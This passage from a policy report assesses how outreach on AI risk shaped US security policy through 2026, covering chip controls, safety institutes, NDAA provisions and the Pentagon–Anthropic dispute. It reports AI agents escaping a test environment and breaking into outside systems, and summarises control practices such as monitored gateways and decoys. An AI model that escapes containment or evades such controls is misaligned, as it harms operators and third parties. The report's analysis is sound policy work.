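| Climate change | Retired officers addressed the Pentagon and Congress | Planning for climate risks, and lower emissions | Safer bases; little from cutting emissions | Adaptation until 2025; no national limit on emissions |

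The advocates wanted different things. Gaither's panel and Teller asked for more weapons and got them, so their success is weak evidence of how officials respond to requests for restraint. But it shows that security officials will listen to outside experts who want a build-up, and that advocates of restraint will have to compete with them.

Where officials chose restraint, they gave up little or got something they already wanted. No military service was relying on anthrax. The locks strengthened the chain of command, and the missile treaty spared both governments an expensive system that might not have worked. By contrast, restraint on missiles in 1961 would have meant taking contracts and prestige away from the Air Force and admitting that the campaign had been wrong.

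What people feared also mattered. Meselson warned about a weapon that anyone could make, and Agnew about a bomb that the wrong person could use. Neither argument depended on how many weapons the Soviets had. The missile gap debate was almost entirely about how many missiles the Soviets had, a number that officials could not check for several years and overestimated by a factor of more than a hundred.

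Restraint was also easier when a government didn't have to trust its rival. The United States was better off with locks on its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviets did, and it could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. Each side could watch the other's missile defences from space. The biological weapons treaty did depend on trust, and it failed.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Commanders want systems that obey orders, so a request for tests, monitoring and reliable off-switches resembles the case for locks, and officials can make such changes alone. A request to stop building more capable systems looks more like asking the Air Force to give up missiles in 1961. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it. An official who feared loss of control might weigh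 that request differently. Officials in 1969 came to see germ weapons as useless, but only after decades of research and with a nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

### How far six cases can be trusted

Six cases are too few to show which condition led officials to choose restraint, especially because the cases of restraint had several things in common. People on both sides also chose these cases to make a point, with critics of outreach citing the missile gap and supporters citing Meselson. Historians rarely write about briefings that officials soon forgot, so the record probably makes both the benefits and the harms of outreach look larger than they are.

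The results are also open to argument. People who judge the biological weapons case by what Washington did will call it a success, but those who judge it by the amount of anthrax in the world may call it a disaster. The missile gap could count as a failure of intelligence more than of the security outlook, and people who think Reagan's programme helped to end the Cold War will judge it differently.

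The cases are not independent either. Nearly all the officials were American, most were thinking about the same rival, and some people appear in more than one case. One result could also undo another. Reagan preferred the advice of a different group of experts, and his missile defence programme put the 1972 treaty under strain within 11 years of its signing.

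## What outreach on AI has produced so far

Since 2019, funders who worry about advanced AI have given more than $100 million to organisations that advise American security officials. The officials have acted on several dangers these organisations raised, including theft, misuse and China's access to chips, but they have not tried to slow American AI development. They did little about the risk of losing control of AI until 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers.

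### Who made the case

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, presented an early version of the argument to defence officials in 2018. In *Technology Roulette*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, he warned that technological superiority is not the same as security, because a lead does not prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on AI risk, funded outreach about the report. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises officials on AI and other new technologies.

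Open Philanthropy repeated Danzig's warning in its grant notice, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races much worse, and that better advice might help. It also worried that CSET could draw the government into AI too early, especially as a regulator. It did not list the risk that research on China's progress might encourage officials to race.

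CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and CSET's lead analyst had followed Chinese technology for the CIA. Two more grants in 2021 raised the center's funding to about $102 million, and by July 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Several of its people joined the Biden administration, including Matheny; Saif Khan, who had studied the chip supply chain; and Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI.

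After Matheny took over the RAND Corporation in 2022, it greatly expanded its work on advanced AI with money from Open Philanthropy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker could steal a model, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre. They defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. They thought that no company could reach the fifth level yet, and that companies would need the national security community's help to get there. Like the MAUD report of 1941 on the atomic bomb, the study turned an alarming possibility into a list of tasks. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which philanthropists partly fund, has since run hundreds of simulations for officials and industry leaders.

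Fellowships are a less public way to reach officials. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another organisation with Open Philanthropy funding, has placed people with technical training in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks since 2022. Critics have accused the programme of spreading one foundation's worries across Washington. The programme's influence is hard to trace because fellows mostly draft what their host offices want and rarely sign the result.

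The boldest request came from Gladstone AI, a small company that the State Department paid about $250,000 to study the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people in government and industry. In its March 2024 report, it recommended a new agency and a law against training any model with more computing power than the agency allowed. Gladstone also suggested making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. The State Department said the report did not represent its views, and no agency took up the limit on training.

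Thirteen months later Gladstone's founders, Jérémie and Edouard Harris, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a guide to a state programme. They still took loss of control seriously, and they may simply have concluded that such a programme was coming. But they had first asked for a limit and were now advising on a crash programme, the shift that critics of outreach expect advocates to make.

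### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Its official reason was that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people.

Khan and others at CSET had argued since 2019 that the United States and a few allies controlled the hardest steps in chipmaking and could deny them to China. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Matheny, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Many AI safety advocates supported the controls partly because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, so a government that tracks them could one day enforce a limit on training. The official reasons for the controls did not include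 this possibility.

The first rule covered only chips that were both very fast and had fast connections to one another, so Nvidia, the leading maker, sold China a version with slower connections. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, it issued a much broader rule that limited most countries' access to chips and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

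The Trump administration withdrew this broader rule in May 2025. That summer it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet the earlier limits. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 Commerce began reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It still kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China.

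Officials defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI safety advocates who had an opinion thought the sales would help China catch up. The episode counts against the view that appeals to national survival override every other consideration, because an administration determined to beat China in AI chose to sell it AI chips. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage to depend on computing power would probably not have sold them.

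### The 2024 Memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a separate memorandum on national security, which he signed in October 2024, while Buchanan was his adviser. Its stated aims were for the United States to lead the world in AI and use it in defence and intelligence, while managing its dangers. The memorandum made foreign spying on American AI companies a counter-intelligence priority. It assigned several agencies to help test models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. It also directed the new American AI Safety Institute to examine whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate building other dangerous models, a version of the worry about loss of control.

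On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from governance first to speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's passages on constitutional rights as lip service.

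Much survived, however. Agencies must still help companies protect their models, including by vetting staff and by stopping rivals from "distilling" a model, which means training a copy on its answers. They must also write standard methods for testing AI and prioritize research on making it reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, a definition an AI safety researcher could accept.

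The purpose of this research is different, though. The official worry is mainly that somebody else will control the military's AI. The memorandum directs agencies to do the research "in fulfillment of mission requirements" and requires that no supplier be able to switch off or alter a system that soldiers depend on. That requirement followed the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Research on control could still help with loss of control, but it is impossible to say how much, partly because the memorandum has a classified annex.

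### Government testing and the renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Both governments said they wanted to understand AI's dangers before the public was exposed to them. The British institute grew out of a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to build "God-like AI". The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, hired Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release.

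Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute kept working on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. In the autumn of 2026, after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

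The American institute has struggled. According to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. It also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. White House officials recently asked its staff to report to them informally. Some critics fear this will let politicians soften the findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring more money.

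Some technical work continues. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with CAISSI, which contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the answers right, while the best got about two thirds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

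The White House has become more involved in testing AI models for hacking ability. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber abilities of the most advanced models. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that it released neither the document nor the measures it would use, and gave no starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. Keeping some of the test questions secret is sensible, because models can learn them, but keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify when the public has no other way to judge whether the tests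 are any good.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Section 1535 creates a steering committee of very senior officials, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must forecast the path to AGI, study what rivals are doing, write a policy for adopting and governing AGI, and assess whether people will be able to override it.

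The idea came through Congress, where a Senate bill had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same chairmen and starting date (Congress Docket, *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, counted the committee as a victory in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The group claims more direct credit for Section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to assess its AI models, and says it helped that section survive final House-Senate negotiations.

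The committee may achieve very little. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so, although the law did not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It is required to meet only once every three months, and its report is due on 31 January 2027, so it may hold three or four meetings before it has to deliver a policy on AGI. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans and suggested that it concentrate on competition with China.

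The act is more concrete about theft. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

### What officials took up and what they left

| Request | Who asked | Official reason | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | CSET researchers, the National Security Commission on AI, officials themselves | China's military and surveillance | Looser since 2025, with some strong chips on sale by licence |
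| Protect model weights | RAND, Gladstone, AI companies | Rivals might steal them | Kept in the 2026 memorandum and strengthened in law |
| Test models for cyber and biological dangers | AI safety researchers and the British government | Find dangers before release | Voluntary, with little published in the United States |
| Prepare the Pentagon for AGI | Senators and advocacy groups | Rivals' progress, and safe adoption | A committee with no staff, whose report is due in January 2027 |
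| Guard against loss of control | AI safety researchers, Gladstone | Incidents in which agents evaded controls | Voluntary guidance since October 2026 |
| Limit or slow the largest training runs | Gladstone, Aguirre and others | None | Not adopted |

As in the Cold War cases, officials agreed to requests when they had to give up little or would gain something they already wanted, such as an edge over a rival. A limit on AI training would deny the military a capability it expects to need.

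In August 2026 Tim Fist and Saif Khan, both now at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with colleagues. The paper proposes ways to prepare for "pacing" the automation of AI research. It suggests that the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and give any company that crosses that line incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work. It also recommends lengthening America's lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Each proposal is reasonable by itself, but an official given the whole list can pursue the lead over China and ignore the pacing. Officials have more or less done that with earlier lists.

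*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked at the Defense Department. Dozens of people are a small part of the national security community, but their answers show that officials can believe in the danger while their departments carry on as before, so it would be a mistake to blame ignorance for the lack of change.

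### After the agents broke out

Until 2026 advocates could describe loss of control only as a forecast or a laboratory result. In July of that year, agents in a test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. By September Anthropic had revealed another hacking incident, which CBS News called the fourth of its kind. If officials had ignored loss of control only because it was hypothetical, these events should have changed their minds.

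They did change what officials write about. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives their definition of an "SI control incident", in which agents take significant actions without instruction and compromise their operator's controls by doing so. An agent that hacks a hospital because a criminal told it to would not count. The definition therefore distinguishes loss of control from misuse, as most earlier American policy did not.

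Under these practices, companies should give agents access only to what a task requires, pass their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch for any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. They should also plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't, and check that the off-switch works before restarting anything. Every practice is voluntary. A company should start or resume training only when its own senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, so nobody outside the company can stop the training.

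The break-ins may also have contributed less to this than the dates suggest. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the document to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to a NIST workshop in May 2026, so officials were already working on AI incidents before the break-ins. The break-ins probably explain why the document focuses on agents that escape, and perhaps why it came out in October. Similarly, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed the cyber testing framework weeks after the break-ins, but Trump had ordered it before them.

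Concern about loss of control has reached higher levels of government too. On 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new task force on AI, asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Other departments have kept to familiar subjects. A Justice Department task force, for example, targets misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

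The incidents have not yet changed security officials' position on slowing down AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and other industry leaders backed him. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing Politico, reports that Troy Meink, the secretary of the air force, replied that the United States must not lose the AI race. Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that an AI system could escape at the Pentagon as easily as anywhere else. No security official is known to have asked for a pause that month, although the support of several company leaders for a slower pace would have given such a request unusually good political cover.

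### What would have happened anyway

The chip controls continued a policy that security officials had begun on their own. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputer centres that the department linked to nuclear weapons research. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign factories that used American technology. By 2022 some restriction on AI chips was likely regardless of what CSET wrote. Its researchers probably helped officials identify the steps in chipmaking that China could not easily replace, which may have led to earlier and more effective controls.

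Protection against theft is an even clearer case. Counter-intelligence officers have always guarded American technology, and they did not need arguments about superintelligence to see that a file worth billions of dollars had to be protected. RAND specified which security measures were needed and how strong they had to be.

Outreach most likely had real influence on testing. In early 2023 no American or British agency was responsible for examining commercial AI models before their release. People from the AI safety field proposed such tests, helped to design them, and in several cases took jobs at the new institutes. Biodefence officials had worried for decades about people making pathogens, and would probably have asked about chatbots eventually without outreach, but they would have been less likely to set up a specialised institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. The Pentagon's AGI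 committee also looks like a product of advocacy, because few defence officials in 2025 would have chosen to name AGI in a statute. But AI companies were using the term constantly by then, and an advocacy group has good reason to exaggerate its role.

Much of the outreach consisted of hiring, so some of the officials who acted had come from the organisations doing the outreach. To estimate what officials would have done without it, one has to guess who would have held Matheny's or Buchanan's job and what that person would have believed. Most plausible replacements would have been at least as worried about China and less worried about accidents.

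So outreach seems to have contributed most to testing and least to the measures that most resemble racing. That puts the record near the last row of the break-even example, where outreach does little good or harm. This estimate could be wrong in either direction, since a few months' delay in the chip controls might have mattered a lot, and the institutes may have found dangers that companies quietly fixed.

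Outsiders may also find it harder in future to know what outreach has produced. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), an online essay, compares the contracts between AI companies and the American military to a one-way mirror, because officials can use everything that public researchers discover but the researchers cannot see what officials do with it. The essay concludes that advocates without a security clearance have lost any say over the most sensitive systems, though it acknowledges that it offers no direct evidence of what officials are doing. Still, if advocates succeed in making AI a security matter, some of the results will probably be secret.

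### Did safety groups lower military standards?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks outreach has done harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and existential risk to weaken the standards that military technology previously met.

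Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of risk, thought that engineers should measure a danger and that the public, through its representatives, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within the limit. Under one common scale, a safety device at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

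AI developers usually test what a model can do in general, or try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and some of them call the result a "safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that, unlike traditional safety assessments, this doesn't set an acceptable level of failure and often doesn't specify what the model will be used for. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen may still be bad at telling a tank from a school bus. They say that an official who hears the word "safety" may approve a system that nobody has shown to be safe in the traditional sense. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to use large AI models. It adopted the developers' style of testing and led to a new office for rapid experiments. They add that commercial models give an enemy new ways into military networks.

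In its shorter public statement, the AI Now Institute concludes that this approach may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The institute wants the military to hold AI to the same context-specific standards as other dangerous technology.

The best reply to this charge is that it blames the wrong people. The largest funder of outreach warned in 2019 that pursuing superiority would make accidents more likely, and gave this as a reason for funding CSET. The officials who have since put speed first gave their own reasons, which did not come from AI safety groups. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the safety researchers' term "alignment" to overrule them, writing in a memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". ARI, a group concerned with AI safety, lobbied to save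 Section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to set its level of scrutiny according to what each system is for. That is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for.

Khlaaf and Myers West published in April 2025, so they could not have considered most of this. Their technical criticism still seems right. General tests of a model's abilities do not show that it will work in a weapon or an intelligence system, and people who brief officials ought to say so plainly. Their claim about causes is much weaker, because the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima itself, and they only infer that talk of existential risk shaped how it tested models. They also group companies that sell AI to the military together with charities that worry about it as "AI technologists", although only the companies profit when the military buys sooner.

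Part of the charge is true. Some people who fear advanced AI have told officials that America must stay ahead of China, and officials who wanted to move fast could quote them. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example, but even the cautious list from Fist and Khan includes the lead over China. These arguments may have added little, because the armed services had wanted AI and feared China's AI for years before *Situational Awareness*.

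Section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish its framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. The framework will give some evidence of where military standards are heading. If it requires proof that each system works in its intended use, the military will have kept the older kind of safety. However, the law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research. Some of the most powerful models could be left out because they have very few users.

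## How far the United States has moved toward a state-led AI programme

The most official call for an AI Manhattan Project came from a congressional commission worried about China, not from people worried about AI safety. Two years later, the United States has no such programme. But officials increasingly talk as if they were in a race, and they have become much more involved with the companies competing in it.

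### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first.

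The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that this rating would give officials priority for every chip Nvidia sold, space in existing data centres, electrical transformers and anything else the project needed, though it would not let them seize anything. Ball thought this came close to government command over the relevant part of the economy.

The commissioners offered almost no evidence for the idea. They had heard 59 witnesses at six hearings and gave a chapter to competition in emerging technologies, but as far as Ball could tell, their report of nearly 800 pages used the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" only in the recommendation itself. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear whether a system that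 only equalled people would count as success. They also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

Ball listed questions that a serious proposal would have to answer: who would lead the project, whether the government would merge companies pursuing different technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could stay, and whether the military would release AGI to the public. He also doubted that the United States would win a race between governments, since China can build power stations and data centres faster. He wondered whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion, but companies have since committed far more than that.

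Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but nothing in the Commission's report supported this claim. At the time, Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

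Ball guessed that some commissioners had inserted the recommendation to see how people would react. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been Senator Chuck Schumer's national security adviser, later confirmed that the idea was his. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. All 12 commissioners voted for the full report, but some may not have cared much about this recommendation.

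Kuiken's argument is harder to test than the one behind the missile gap. Satellites could disprove an estimate of Soviet missiles, but Kuiken asked his colleagues to act without an estimate, so no finding about China could have changed his advice. When Axios asked him about loss of control, he said he would rather have AGI in American hands than Chinese ones. He accepted that there were risks along the way and said people would have to discuss them, but his answer did not address whether anyone could control AGI.

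There is no public sign that AI safety groups asked for the recommendation. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had made a similar case five months earlier, and the commissioners may well have read it, but Kuiken did not mention it when he explained his reasoning.

### What Congress did instead

Congress never created the programme, but it did create the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the committee in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), and it became law under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists another measure from the same law, a task force to build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which the military can train and test AI. A crash programme would need something like these sandboxes,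 but any careful buyer of software would too, so the task force alone does not show that such a programme is planned.

The commissioners have since taken up other subjects as well. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy their most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that relayed a Reuters story. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers subjects including data, the "AI tech stack", undersea competition and commodity markets.

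Other members of Congress want a different kind of state support. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which two chairmen warned that American businesses had come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through rural phone networks. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and they think the country lacks a cheap open-weight model close to the frontier. Unlike with a secret weapon, the government would want everyone to have a copy of such a model.

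### The Genesis Mission and the borrowed name

The Trump administration was comparing its AI plans to the Manhattan Project before it had a specific programme. Energy secretary Chris Wright, for example, used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2". On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, preferred to compare it with the Apollo programme.

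The Genesis Mission is a plan to use AI in science, with the stated aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. It directs the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and still runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform. Researchers will train models on the data and use AI agents to design and run experiments. The department had 60 days to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

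This has some features of a crash programme. Officials choose the problems, collaborators have to meet security and vetting rules, and the order sets deadlines in days. In the order, Trump describes a race for global technological dominance. But the order does not set AGI as a goal, and it depends on money from Congress. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million of related investments and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The companies keep their own models and plans.

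For now, the Genesis Mission is closer to a very large scientific computing programme than to a crash programme, but it could make a later crash programme easier. It gives the department experience working with every leading AI company and a system for deciding who can use sensitive data. A future president could redirect it, just as a president could redirect Hammond's proposed safety project.

### Who is paying

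Hammond puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, or roughly $26 billion today. Tom's Hardware, using figures from the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 28 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

| | Amount | Multiple of the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total, in today's money | about $26 billion | 1 |
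| Four companies' capital spending plans for 2026 | about $725 billion | about 28 |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, July 2025 (maximum) | $800 million | about 0.03 |
| Genesis Mission investments announced in December 2025 | about $320 million | about 0.01 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The companies' figure includes warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, and much of the computing serves ordinary customers. The economy is also far larger now. As a share of American GDP, the bomb project peaked at about 0.4%, and the four companies' plans come to a little over 2%. Even so, companies are already spending most of the money a crash programme would need, and hardly any of it comes from the government.

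The government has mostly helped companies build AI infrastructure. It offered them federal land for data centres, told agencies to speed up permits, and took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. At the White House in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan that OpenAI and its partners would fund themselves. The Pentagon is not known to have given AI equipment the DX priority rating that the commissioners wanted. The rating would do little for companies that can already outbid everyone else for chips, but officials could use it to decide which company gets them.

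The Manhattan Project also worked through contracts with industry, as Kuiken pointed out to Axios. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. So the fact that companies do the work today does not show whether the programme is state-led. But General Groves decided what DuPont built, and DuPont could not sell plutonium to anyone else, whereas AI companies decide what to train and sell it to the public.

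### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials came closest to giving an AI company orders in a dispute about how the military could use a finished model. Anthropic had one of the Pentagon contracts, and its model, Claude, was running on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

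In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline. He threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry, or to name it a supply-chain risk, a label officials had reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was indispensable and the second that it was too dangerous to buy from. Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

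Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Neither side got everything it wanted, but the June 2026 memorandum made the Pentagon's position on suppliers official policy. Anthropic was back at the White House by September, when it signed an accord with the president.

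This is mixed evidence that the United States is moving toward a crash programme. Hegseth was willing to threaten a company with emergency powers over its safety limits, which should worry anyone who hopes security officials will protect such limits. But he wanted to control how the military used Anthropic's model and did not try to direct what the company trained next. He also eventually expelled the company. A government trying to gather all its best researchers in one effort would be unlikely to start by expelling a leading laboratory; General Groves kept Szilard on the bomb project despite distrusting him.

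### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

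The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An official who now promises that America will lead the world in super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots, drones or tax software rather than a system far more capable than people. A plan to build such a system would also be harder to notice among other documents that use the term.

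On 3 December officials met the companies again to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also agreed to announce by then how they will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

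The deadlines the government has negotiated with AI companies are for audits and controls, whereas the Manhattan Project's deadline was for the bomb. However, the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said its purpose is to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super ..." (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

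Trump is treating AI as a security matter by handing AI policy to the head of the intelligence agencies. The other members of the Super Intelligence Force have more varied roles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Clayton once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has cited its methods and the Federal Reserve's as models for managing AI's risks.

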